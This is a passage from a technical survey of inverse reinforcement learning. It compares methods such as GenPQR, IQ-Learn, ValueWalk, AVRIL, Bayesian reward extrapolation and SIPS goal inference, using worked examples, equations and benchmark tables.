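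An earlier neural-network method, DeepPQR (Geng and colleagues, 2020), also starts from an estimated policy, but it learns the values only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. The tests ran GenPQR and DeepPQR with the same estimated policy on a simulated problem with continuous states and a known reward, repeating each test 100 times. With 200 demonstrations and an anchor action chosen 16% of the time, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91 in the reward, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, and ran in about 30% less time. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

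The gap between DeepPQR's and GenPQR's errors was widest with many actions. With 2,500 demonstrations, going from five actions to 40 reduced the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use transitions from every action.

A further test, with 20 actions, replaced the anchor action with average outcomes from a separate dataset, as in the hospital example. With 5,000 trajectories in that dataset, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor action. With 100 trajectories, the two methods were about equally accurate.

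An agent's reward is harder to infer when it rarely takes some actions, as the error bound for GenPQR shows. The bound contains the factor 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability the agent gives to any action, and a similar factor that grows as the anchor actions used in the normalisation become rarer. For an anchor action with probability 0.01, each factor is 10. A highly reliable agent seldom takes any action but its best one, so the observer has little evidence about how bad the alternatives are. If the agent never makes mistakes, the logarithms of the alternatives' probabilities are undefined.

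Estimates computed from flexible classifiers also tend to be biased, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) derives corrections for quantities such as the expected return of a new policy, or the return the agent would get if some of its actions were no longer available. The correction estimates how far small errors in the choice probabilities and transitions would shift the answer, and removes that shift to first order. If the choice probabilities and transitions are estimated accurately enough, the corrected estimates have the smallest variance possible in large samples without assuming a particular form for the reward. They also require every action to have a probability safely above zero.

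### A single objective

Repeated regression also has a weakness: each round fits a function to targets computed from the previous fit, so errors can grow. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data. The guarantee for GenPQR rules out divergence by assuming that the data cover the states the normalising policy would visit and that the regression can represent each new set of targets almost exactly.

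Kang and colleagues instead look for one Q-function that minimises

$$E\left[-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}\{a = a_0\}\Big(g(s) + \gamma E[V_Q(s') \mid s,a] - Q(s,a)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here π_Q and V_Q are the choice probabilities and state values that follow from Q. The first term alone is ordinary behaviour cloning, and it determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The second term applies the Bellman equation to the anchor action, which determines the levels of the Q-values. With unlimited data and a correct anchor, the agent's true Q-function is the only minimiser on the states the agent can reach.

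The average over next states inside the square is hard to estimate because a recording contains only one next state for each action. Replacing the average with the value of that one state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the loss. If an attempt to stay in room A ended in B half the time, and V(A) and V(B) were 2.77 and 1.39, the extra loss would be 0.12. Minimising the loss could then wrongly move the two values closer together. Kang and colleagues cancel the extra term by training a second function to predict V(s′) from s and a, and subtracting its squared prediction error. The observer then has to predict one number for each action instead of a probability distribution over next states, which saves a lot of computation when states have many variables.

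Training alternates between the two functions. Kang and colleagues prove that it converges to the best solution, because every local minimum of the objective is also a global one. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The error from stopping the training early shrinks only as T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it can take 16 times as many steps. In simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or outperformed the existing ones. Kang and colleagues call a method scalable if it can handle 20¹⁰ states, or about ten trillion, and they include their own. Their method still learns the levels only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action, so it remains a problem if the agent rarely takes that action.

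Avoiding a transition model helps only until the observer wants to use the reward in a changed environment. That is also when knowing the reward is more useful than having a copy of the behaviour, as the blocked door showed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting behaviour after the transitions change requires a model of the new transitions and planning with it. Hotz and Miller made a similar point in 1993, but noted an exception when the data include another agent who already behaves as the first would in the new conditions. Otherwise the observer has to solve a forward problem for each prediction, which is still far fewer than one for each candidate reward.

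### Continuous actions

A robot arm chooses from a continuous range of movements, so an observer cannot list a probability for each one. The counterpart of the log-ratio formula compares an action with its immediate neighbours:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \alpha\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The left-hand side is the direction in which a small change to the action would make it more typical of the agent. A diffusion policy, which is a neural network that imitates demonstrations, learns something very close to this direction. It starts from a random action and removes noise in small steps, each of which moves the action towards what the expert would do.

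Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use such a network to recover a reward in three stages:

1. Train a Q-function whose gradient matches the directions from the diffusion policy, while giving the expert's actions slightly higher values than nearby ones. Then estimate the soft value of each state from sampled actions.
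2. Find an offset b(s) to add to all the values in each state.
3. Train a reward function to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′) on recorded transitions.

Each stage runs once, using the finished output of the one before. No stage interacts with the environment, but the method needs recordings of a simple reference policy, such as random movement, as well as the expert's demonstrations.

Stage 2 is necessary because the gradient shows how Q changes between actions but not its level. Adding an offset b(s) to the values changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping, so the behaviour cannot determine the offset. Chen and colleagues choose an offset that keeps the implied rewards small and makes the values zero in states where the task has ended. The zero values follow from the task, but keeping rewards small is only a preference, which the agent's true reward need not satisfy. A correct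 anchor action would therefore give a stronger basis for choosing the reward.

They compared it with eight other methods on six simulated tasks, including three mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen. It was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. The smallest maze took 0.43 hours, compared with 1.38 for AIRL and 9.76 for the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues. The advantage was narrower on the largest maze, which took 1.80 hours, compared with 3.05 for the fastest competitor.

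The recovered rewards also correlated more strongly with the true ones, averaging 0.77 over the six tasks, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Results got worse when Chen and colleagues used only half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns the shape of the Q-function only around actions the expert took.

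## Scoring candidates without planning

Hotz–Miller inversion gives the observer a single reward, computed from choice probabilities that a short recording may not have enough data to estimate. A Bayesian observer looks for the whole range of rewards that could explain the recording, so it has to test many candidates. It can still avoid planning if it chooses the candidates, or the evidence, so that each test takes little computation.

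### Searching over Q-values

Getting from a reward to Q-values takes planning. Getting from Q-values to a reward takes one application of the Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the two-door example, unlocking the left door has a Q-value of 0.81 and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.9, so the reward for unlocking is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. If the observer raises the 0.81 to 1 and leaves the other Q-values alone, the implied reward for unlocking becomes 0.19, and the implied reward for any action that leads to the state before unlocking falls by 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.17. Every table of Q-values is the exact solution for a single reward, so an observer can search over Q-values without missing any reward or counting one twice.

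*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a sampler called ValueWalk. With a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, each step goes as follows:

1. Propose a new table Q, with one entry for each state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state under Q. Combine these choices with the transition probabilities in a matrix P̄, which gives the probability of moving from each state and action to each next state and its best action.
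3. Compute the reward R = (I − γP̄)Q.
4. Score R under the prior, and score the recorded actions with the Boltzmann formula, which needs only Q.
5. Multiply the two scores by the determinant of I − γP̄.
6. Accept or reject Q and R together, by comparing the result with the score of the current table.

The determinant corrects for the prior being defined over rewards while the sampler moves through Q-values. In a world with one state, one action and γ = 0.9, the Q-value is ten times the reward, so a range of rewards 1 unit wide becomes a range of Q-values 10 units wide. The same probability is spread over ten times the range, so its density falls to a tenth, which is 1 − γ. The determinant makes this correction for a whole table of Q-values. It changes only when the best action changes in some state, so a program can store it between steps. In practice, leaving it out made no significant difference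 to the samples.

Computing the score from the Q-values takes only ordinary arithmetic, so a program can also compute the gradient, which is how the score changes with each Q-value. ValueWalk replaces the strict choice of the best action with a smooth approximation for this purpose. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, uses the gradient to propose tables that are far from the current one but still plausible. PolicyWalk changes one reward by a small fixed amount at a time, so it needs many steps to move far.

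The paper compares the two on small grids, along with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Successive samples resemble each other, so the table gives seconds per effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
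| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Using gradients accounts for a factor of about 13, and searching over Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. The two methods produced statistically indistinguishable posteriors on the smallest grid, so the extra speed did not come from a less accurate posterior.

These grids are tiny, however, and the method still uses a full table. Computing R takes about as much work as one sweep of value iteration, while a full solve takes dozens of sweeps. This saves a constant factor but doesn't address the exponential growth in the number of states. For larger problems, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that represents Q and computes rewards only at a chosen set of states and actions. The prior then constrains the reward only at those points.

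### One Q-function for a whole posterior

Chan and van der Schaar had earlier used the same equation in a much faster method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). It doesn't sample. It trains one neural network to output a normal distribution q over the reward of each state and action, and a second to output a single Q-function. For each recorded state s, action a, next state s′ and next action a′, training tries to increase

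$$\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(r \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(r)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term rewards the Q-function for predicting the agent's action. The second keeps q close to the prior p, and the third makes q assign a high density to the reward that the Q-function implies. Both networks train together, with no inner loop. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this is faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples required.

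They acknowledge that the shortcut is "theoretically suspect". Each reward has its own Q-function, so a single Q-function cannot represent a distribution of rewards. As a result, q can become far too narrow. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, λ = 1, and the Q-function implies a reward of 0 for some action. With the Q-function held fixed, the last two terms are highest when q has zero width, even if the observer has seen the action only once. The true posterior would still be wide, because many other Q-functions fit a single observation.

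*Walking the Values* shows this on a 9-state grid. The agent starts in one corner and heads for a goal in another with a reward of 10, avoiding a square between them with a penalty of 30. From 50 recorded steps, AVRIL gave much narrower reward distributions than ValueWalk for some squares, and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous square. It also rated the dangerous square no worse than most others, because the agent never stepped there and AVRIL does not use the transition probabilities. A version that did use them corrected this second error.

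The full posterior also showed a dependence between rewards that separate normal distributions can't express. The goal ends the episode, so an agent might go there to collect a reward or to escape from squares that it dislikes. Some of ValueWalk's samples therefore had a mildly negative reward at the goal, but only together with negative rewards elsewhere.

On three control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, and ValueWalk did so with fewer. With little data, AVRIL could be confidently wrong. In the landing task, it initially gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 0.00005, although only four actions were available. But AVRIL took one to five minutes to train, while ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, using networks with at most two layers of 24 units.

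AVRIL's speed makes it usable on problems where sampling would be very slow. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator or give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the competing methods. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Neither result tests the width of the posterior, and nobody knows the doctors' true reward.

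### Letting a penalty choose the reward

An observer who needs only one reward can drop the distribution altogether. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the nested loop of maximum-entropy IRL. Once Q is given, the best policy follows from the Boltzmann formula and the reward from the soft Bellman equation, so the two loops reduce to one search over Q. With α = 1, the version with a squared penalty maximises

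$$E_{\text{expert}}\big[r_Q(s,a)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,E\big[V_Q(s_0)\big] - \lambda\, E_{\text{expert}}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big]$$

where V_Q is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, s₀ is the starting state and r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V_Q(s′)]. With a table of Q-values, the objective has a single peak, so there is no adversarial training to destabilise. When actions are continuous, nobody can compute V_Q exactly, and Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate it.

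Kang shows that, along the expert's trajectories, the discounted state values in the first two terms cancel in the same way as shaping terms, leaving the average of Q(s, a) − V_Q(s). This is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, so without the penalty IQ-Learn would be ordinary behaviour cloning. Adding any number c(s) to all the Q-values in a state changes the reward by potential shaping but leaves the first two terms unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of these rewards the method returns.

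The two-room agent shows the effect. Suppose the observer knows its choice probabilities exactly, weights each action by the agent's long-run share of time, and uses a penalty just strong enough to break the tie. The method selects a reward of −0.81 for staying in A and 0.18 for switching. Under this reward, the predicted probability that the agent will switch in A when the door is blocked is 0.73. If table 1 is the true reward, the correct probability is 0.86, and more data would not reduce the error. The selected reward also depends on how often the agent visits each room, which may have nothing to do with what it wants. A stronger penalty would also distort the fitted choice probabilities.

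Garg and colleagues offer other penalties, such as a limit on the size of the reward or on how quickly it changes between similar states. Much like a prior, each penalty favors one kind of reward, and the agent's actual reward may be of a different kind.

IQ-Learn did very well as an imitation method. From one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, its rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but a high correlation in the original environment doesn't show that the reward would predict behaviour in another. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's transitions and do not transfer easily.

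### When the observer sees only one outcome

Computing a reward from Q-values requires averaging over possible next states. An observer without a model of the environment often has only the one next state that was recorded. All three methods can use that state in place of the average, but the reward they infer then depends partly on which next state happened to occur.

Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 4.5. The observer, using the state that followed, would compute a reward of 4.5 − 9 = −4.5 after the good outcome and 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 after the bad one. These average to the correct reward of 0, but their squares average to 20.25 rather than 0. The excess is the variance term from the last section, and Kang notes that collecting more data does not reduce it.

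The consequences differ from method to method:

- In IQ-Learn, the first two terms are unaffected because they use only averages. The penalty, however, treats a reward of 0 as if its square were 20.25, and so pushes the values of the two outcomes together.
- In ValueWalk, the error enters through the prior. Under a normal prior with standard deviation 1, a reward of 4.5 or −4.5 is about 25,000 times less plausible than 0. If the prior scores each transition separately, the sampler will tend to avoid the true Q-values.
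- In AVRIL, chance appears as uncertainty about the reward. With λ = 1, a standard normal prior and the true Q-values, the best-fitting q has a standard deviation of 2.1, however many times the observer has seen the action.

With λ = 1, AVRIL can therefore assign no uncertainty to a predictable action after one observation, but still assign uncertainty to an unpredictable action however many observations it has.

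The bias disappears when each action has only one possible outcome, as in pole balancing and the double pendulum, so good results on those tasks provide little evidence about its effect elsewhere. It can arise in a hospital, where two similar patients can respond differently to the same treatment. An observer with a simulator can average over several next states, and averaging over ten cuts the excess from 20.25 to about 2. ValueWalk can also sample the transition probabilities along with the Q-values, though this adds many more unknowns. The correction by Kang and colleagues removes the excess without a transition model.

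### Ranking whole trajectories

Another way to avoid planning is to change the evidence. An action reveals what an agent wants only through its consequences, so scoring it requires Q-values. If someone has watched two complete recordings and judged which is better, the observer can simply add up the candidate reward over each. Brown and Niekum use the standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

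$$P(\tau_j \text{ preferred to } \tau_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, r(\tau_j))}{\exp(\kappa\, r(\tau_i)) + \exp(\kappa\, r(\tau_j))}, \qquad r(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r(s)$$

Here τ is a recording, and κ measures how reliably the judge prefers the recording with more reward. When κ = 1, the judge prefers a recording whose reward is 2 over one whose reward is 1 with probability 0.73. The formula contains no Q-values or transition probabilities.

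Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed this into a method for Atari games, called Bayesian reward extrapolation:

1. Train a neural network to summarise each screen as 64 numbers. It learns from the rankings and from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action came between two screens.
2. Freeze this network and write the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.
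3. Add up the 64 numbers over each recording and store the totals.
4. Propose new weights, multiply them by the stored totals to get the summed reward of each recording, and score the rankings.
5. Accept or reject the weights, and return to step 4.

With 12 recordings, testing a proposal takes 768 multiplications and 66 comparisons, however long the recordings are. A laptop could therefore draw the 100,000 samples mentioned earlier in about five minutes without its graphics processor. The observer still needs planning to get a policy, but has to train a game-playing program only once, for example on the posterior mean reward.

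The speed depends on freezing the network. The posterior covers only the final 64 weights, so if the network's features omit something that matters in the game, every sample omits it too. Brown and colleagues list good features among the assumptions behind their confidence bounds.

They also compared rankings with demonstrations on 100 random 36-square grids, small enough for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The table shows how much less return the learned policy earned than the best possible policy.

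| Method and data | 2 recordings | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Ranking method, ranked random behaviour | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, the same kind of random behaviour | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Ranking method, optimal demonstrations ranked above random behaviour | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

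Two good demonstrations were far more useful than two ranked recordings. Two recordings provide a single comparison, while each step of a good demonstration shows that the agent preferred one action to all the others available. Using that information requires planning, because the observer has to work out where the other actions would have led. With ten recordings, the ranking method had caught up, although the recordings showed only random behaviour. Bayesian IRL did badly with random behaviour because it assumed the agent was almost perfect, and it could not use the rankings. The rankings in this test came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, whereas a human judge could make some.

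Rankings can also reveal differences in reward that no number of demonstrations can. Staying in room A and staying in room B both have a reward of 0 in table 1, but have rewards of −1.39 and −0.69 respectively in table 2. The two tables produce identical behaviour, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Suppose a judge compares two one-step recordings, one of staying in A and one of staying in B. With κ = 1, a judge with the rewards in table 1 prefers each half the time, while one with the rewards in table 2 prefers B with probability 2/3. Enough of these comparisons would distinguish the tables.

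This works only if the judge adds up the rewards in the recording. If the judge also considers what is likely to happen after it ends, they are judging something closer to Q-values, and the observer would mistake some of the future's value for immediate reward. The observer also can't tell from rankings of equal-length recordings whether a constant has been added to the reward of every state, because this doesn't change any of the comparisons.

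A ranking of recordings can also indicate how to improve on the best of them. In five Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 mediocre recordings, ranked by their game scores. Programs trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best recording in every game. In Breakout, they averaged 391, compared with 32 for the best recording. GAIL, which trains a program to match observed behaviour, scored less than 1.

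However, the ranked recordings could not fully separate playing well from playing for a long time, because better players survive longer. In Beam Rider, a program that did nothing for 99,994 steps scored no points but had a higher expected return under the posterior than any of the four genuine players tested. The posterior did show that this estimate was risky, since the program's fifth-percentile return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best player. A single best-fitting reward would not have provided this range. In Seaquest, doing nothing looked good even at the fifth percentile, and the error disappeared only when Brown and colleagues added a ranked recording of a do-nothing program.

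## Inferring goals online by planning only when needed

An observer who wants to help with a task in progress usually has only a list of possible goals and a few observed actions, without ranked recordings or a large sample of past choices. They need to estimate the goal before the next action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) for this situation, in response to the intractability argument. The observer still plans, but assumes that the agent plans only part of its route at a time, so the observer never has to plan much further ahead than the agent has.

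### An agent that plans a little at a time

The Boltzmann model describes an agent that knows the Q-value of every action and sometimes picks a poor one anyway. In SIPS, the agent's mistakes come from planning too little. At each step, the simulated agent does the following:

1. If its plan already contains an action for the current state, it takes that action.
2. If not, it draws a search budget η, the largest number of states it will examine.
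3. It searches outwards from the current state until it reaches the goal or uses up the budget.
4. It adds the route to the last state it selected to its plan, and takes the first action on that route.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* gives each state it discovers a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the number of actions needed to reach s and h(s) is a quick heuristic estimate of the number still to go. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The simulated agent instead picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/ν), where ν sets the amount of noise. In the main tests ν was 0.1, so a state is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked than one whose score is lower by 1. This makes the search close to ordinary A* with ties broken at random.

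Much of the variation comes from the budget, which follows a negative binomial distribution:

$$P(\eta = k) = \binom{k+r-1}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^r$$

This is the distribution of the number of heads a biased coin shows before its r-th tail, where q is the probability of heads. Each head lets the agent examine one more state. The main tests use r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of rq/(1 − q) = 38 states. About one search in ten covers fewer than ten states, and about one in 28 covers a hundred or more.

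The heuristic determines what kind of mistakes a short search produces. In the maze, h is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the gem, ignoring walls and doors. A short search may therefore end at a square close to the gem but on the wrong side of a locked door, before it has gone far enough to establish which keys the agent needs. As a result, the model predicts that an agent will sometimes walk towards its gem and have to go back for a key, or waste its only key on a door that brings it a little closer.

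### Weighted guesses about goals and plans

The observer can't see the agent's plans, and the exact posterior over goals would require a sum over every series of plans the agent might have made. SIPS approximates this sum with a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses. Each guess consists of a goal, a plan for reaching it and the path that a simulated agent has followed so far. The observer works as follows:

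1. Give every guess a goal and a weight of 1.
2. When the real agent acts, move every simulated agent forward one step along its plan. If a plan has run out, draw a new budget and search for the next part.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observed state, given the state that the simulated agent has reached.
4. Add up the weights of the guesses that share a goal. Each goal's share of the total is its estimated posterior probability.
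5. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, resample: draw a new set of guesses from the old one, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
6. After resampling, propose a change to each guess. Either switch its goal, favouring goals near the agent's current position, and simulate a new path from the start, or replan from around the moment when its path left the agent's. Accept or reject the change with a rule of the same kind as PolicyWalk's.

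Most of the saving comes from step 2. A guess whose plan covers the next five actions needs no search until those actions are over. Step 6, called rejuvenation, lets the observer return to a goal that resampling has eliminated.

In step 3, the observer tolerates small differences between the simulated and the real path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the agent's observed position as noisy, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. Compared with an exact match, a guess that is one square off has its weight divided by e⁸, or about 3,000, and a guess that is two squares off has its weight divided by about 10¹⁴. An error about a single fact, such as whether a door is open, divides the weight by only 19.

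### A detour in the maze

In one test, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which is behind two locked doors. It picks up one key but passes a second, unlocks the first door, and then has to go back for the second key.

At first, all three gems are plausible goals. When the agent picks up the first key, the red gem becomes less likely because reaching it doesn't require that key, and the yellow gem becomes the most likely goal. The yellow gem becomes more likely still when the agent passes the second key without taking it and unlocks the first door. An agent seeking the blue gem would do this only if it stopped planning too early to discover that it would need both keys.

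Then, after about 17 actions, the agent turns around. A simulated agent heading for the yellow gem takes another step forward, which leaves it two squares from the real agent, and its weight drops sharply. A simulated agent heading for the blue gem can replan at the door and turn back for the key, so the posterior switches to blue.

The comparison method is the informed version of Bayesian IRL described earlier, which is given the states in the test trajectories in advance. It reacts much more slowly, because a Boltzmann-rational agent often undoes its own actions. Suppose the yellow gem is ten actions away, the blue gem is twenty actions away by way of the second key, and the agent can only step forward or back. With γ = 0.9 and the comparison's α of 5, an agent that wants yellow steps back with probability 0.41, and one that wants blue does so with probability 0.53. One step back therefore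 favours blue by only 1.3 to 1, so it takes about nine such steps for the odds to reach 10 to 1.

Discounting causes a further distortion. A step toward both gems has probability 0.59 if the agent wants the nearer one and 0.53 if it wants the farther one, so the step counts as evidence for the nearer gem. This is why the informed baseline became more confident in the red gem during the first eight actions.

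SIPS can also recognise a goal that the agent has made unreachable. In another trajectory, the agent ignores two keys it needs and uses the one it has on the first door to the blue gem. SIPS identified the blue gem two steps before the agent unlocked the door. The informed baseline favoured the red gem, and its estimate stopped changing once the agent could no longer reach any gem. (For this example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave SIPS a better heuristic, which measures distance through the maze and ignores only the doors.)

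People's judgements resembled SIPS's inferences more than the informed baseline's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed participants ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked every six steps which gem the agent wanted. On the trajectory with the detour, the average answers correlated at 0.99 with SIPS and 0.80 with the informed baseline. Over all ten, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51. The exact figures are unreliable because this was a pilot study with eight participants according to the paper, or five according to its supplement, but the gap between the two methods is large.

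### Speed and accuracy on four problems

The main experiments measured how quickly and accurately each method inferred goals. They used the maze, the taxi problem, the computer network and a fourth problem called Block Words, in which the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The uninformed baseline is Bayesian IRL with value iteration on randomly chosen states. The table gives the average time per observed action and, in brackets, how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory.

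| Problem | States | Goals | SIPS | Uninformed baseline | Informed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 2.55 s (0.67) | 0.16 s (0.92) | 0.12 s (0.86) |
| Doors, Keys and Gems (the maze) | about 10⁵ | 3 | 0.86 s (0.74) | 154 s (0.33) | 7.01 s (0.80) |
| Block Words | about 10⁵ | 5 | 4.15 s (0.91) | 63.6 s (0.56) | 2.12 s (0.96) |
| Computer network | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 28.0 s (0.87) | 1,069 s (0.05) | 6.00 s (1.00) |

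In the taxi problem, where value iteration easily covers the whole state space, SIPS is slower and less accurate. On the three larger problems, SIPS clearly beats the uninformed baseline. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Tan, 2025), a grant proposal by the SIPS paper's lead author, puts the speed-up over earlier methods at 100 to 1,000 times. Measured by average time per action, only the maze result falls in that range, at 179 times. The speed-up is 15 times for Block Words and 38 times for the network.

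The times are also only roughly comparable, because the methods ran in different programming languages on different computers. The number of states visited is a fairer measure. In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states per trajectory, while the uninformed baseline made 250,000 updates. With 30 guesses and an average budget of 38 states per search, that is about two searches per guess.

The averages spread the start-up time over a trajectory of about 20 actions. In the maze, SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start and 0.70 seconds for each further action, while the informed baseline took 150 seconds to start and 0.12 seconds per action. An observer that watched people in the same maze for more than about 250 actions would therefore spend less time in total by planning in advance, if it knew which states mattered. SIPS is most useful when the environment keeps changing or the observer sees it only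 once. Even then, it wasn't always fast enough to help. On the computer network, it needed more than six minutes to start because it has to make an initial plan for every guess.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a plan-recognition method that finds an optimal plan for every goal after every action. Late in the trajectories, it was at least as accurate as SIPS on all four problems, but it took two to 13 times as long per action. It assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it cannot explain a failed plan. After the agent wasted its key in the example above, the method went back to giving each gem a probability of one third.

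### Agents that plan differently

These results partly reflect how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the test data. Some trajectories were optimal, but the rest, probably the majority judging by the reported averages, came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes, with the same values of r, q and ν. The team therefore ran further tests with other kinds of agent. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first late in the trajectory.

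| Who produced the trajectories | Maze | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed model | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| The same model with an average budget of 8 states | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| An optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The results for people are encouraging, though the sample is small. In the maze, SIPS performed worse on the Boltzmann-rational agent, the kind most IRL methods assume.

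Part of the loss in the second row comes from the agent's more erratic behaviour, which would make its goal harder to infer under any model. But in the maze, SIPS scored 0.73 on the same kind of trajectories when it assumed the right budget, so the wrong assumption accounts for most of the drop there. The assumed heuristic mattered even more. In Block Words, SIPS scored 0.77 when it assumed the agent's own heuristic. When it assumed a cruder one that only counts the unfinished parts of the goal, it scored 0.33, not far above the 0.20 expected from guessing. An observer who uses SIPS therefore relies on a fairly specific account of how the agent searches to interpret its detours.

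### Ten guesses for every goal

SIPS avoids planning over the whole state space, but it still has to plan for each goal. The speed tests used ten guesses per goal, or 200 for the computer network. In the earlier example of a world with ten two-state features and 59,049 possible goals, ten guesses per goal would require about 590,000 searches before the agent had moved. With an average budget of 38 states per search, these would cover more than 22 million states. Using fewer guesses than goals would save time, but most goals would then start without a guess. SIPS also cannot add a goal to the posterior at any stage if it isn't on the list of possible goals.

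Ten guesses per goal can also be too few. A particle filter approaches the exact posterior as the number of guesses grows, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy with a small set. If each guess about the true goal has a one in five chance of matching the agent's plan, all ten will miss about 11% of the time.

The network results suggest that this happened often. On trajectories from the assumed model, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 after half of the trajectory, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A standard deviation that large around an average of 0.80 is possible only if nearly every value is close to 0 or 1, so SIPS had almost entirely ruled out the true goal in about one trajectory in five. The average was still 0.80 after three quarters of the trajectory, so further evidence didn't help. The plan-recognition method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.99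 at the halfway point, so the actions were informative enough to identify the goal.

Rejuvenation is meant to repair such errors, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out of the speed tests because it is hard to tune and requires more planning. The detour example, where the method recovered from a wrong conclusion much as a person would, used rejuvenation and 30 guesses per goal. The speeds in the table were measured on a different version of the method.

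### From guessed plans to estimated costs

Later work by the same group changed the model of the agent so that the observer no longer has to guess its plans. For each goal, the observer examines up to B states around the agent's current position, estimates the cost of finishing from there, and keeps the estimates to guide the next search. Engineers call this real-time heuristic search. The probability of an action is then

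$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\, \hat C_g(s,a)\big)$$

where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the cheapest route to goal g that begins with action a.

For a given goal, this calculation involves no random choices, so the observer needs only one guess per goal. With G goals and T actions, the observer can compute the posterior under this model exactly in time of order G × B × T. The noise is again in the agent's choice of actions, as in the Boltzmann model, but the costs come from a limited search.

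The new formula also removes the distortion caused by discounting. If each action costs 1, a step away from the gem adds 2 to the cost of the route, however far away the gem is. With α = 1 and accurate estimates, the agent is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to step towards the gem as away from it. In the simplified detour, each step back would favour the blue gem by 7.4 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a related system for stories told in words, runs A* to find the optimal cost for each state and action that comes up during inference. This still avoids a table of every state, but it saves less computation per state because each search must reach the goal.

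### Goals that are not on a list

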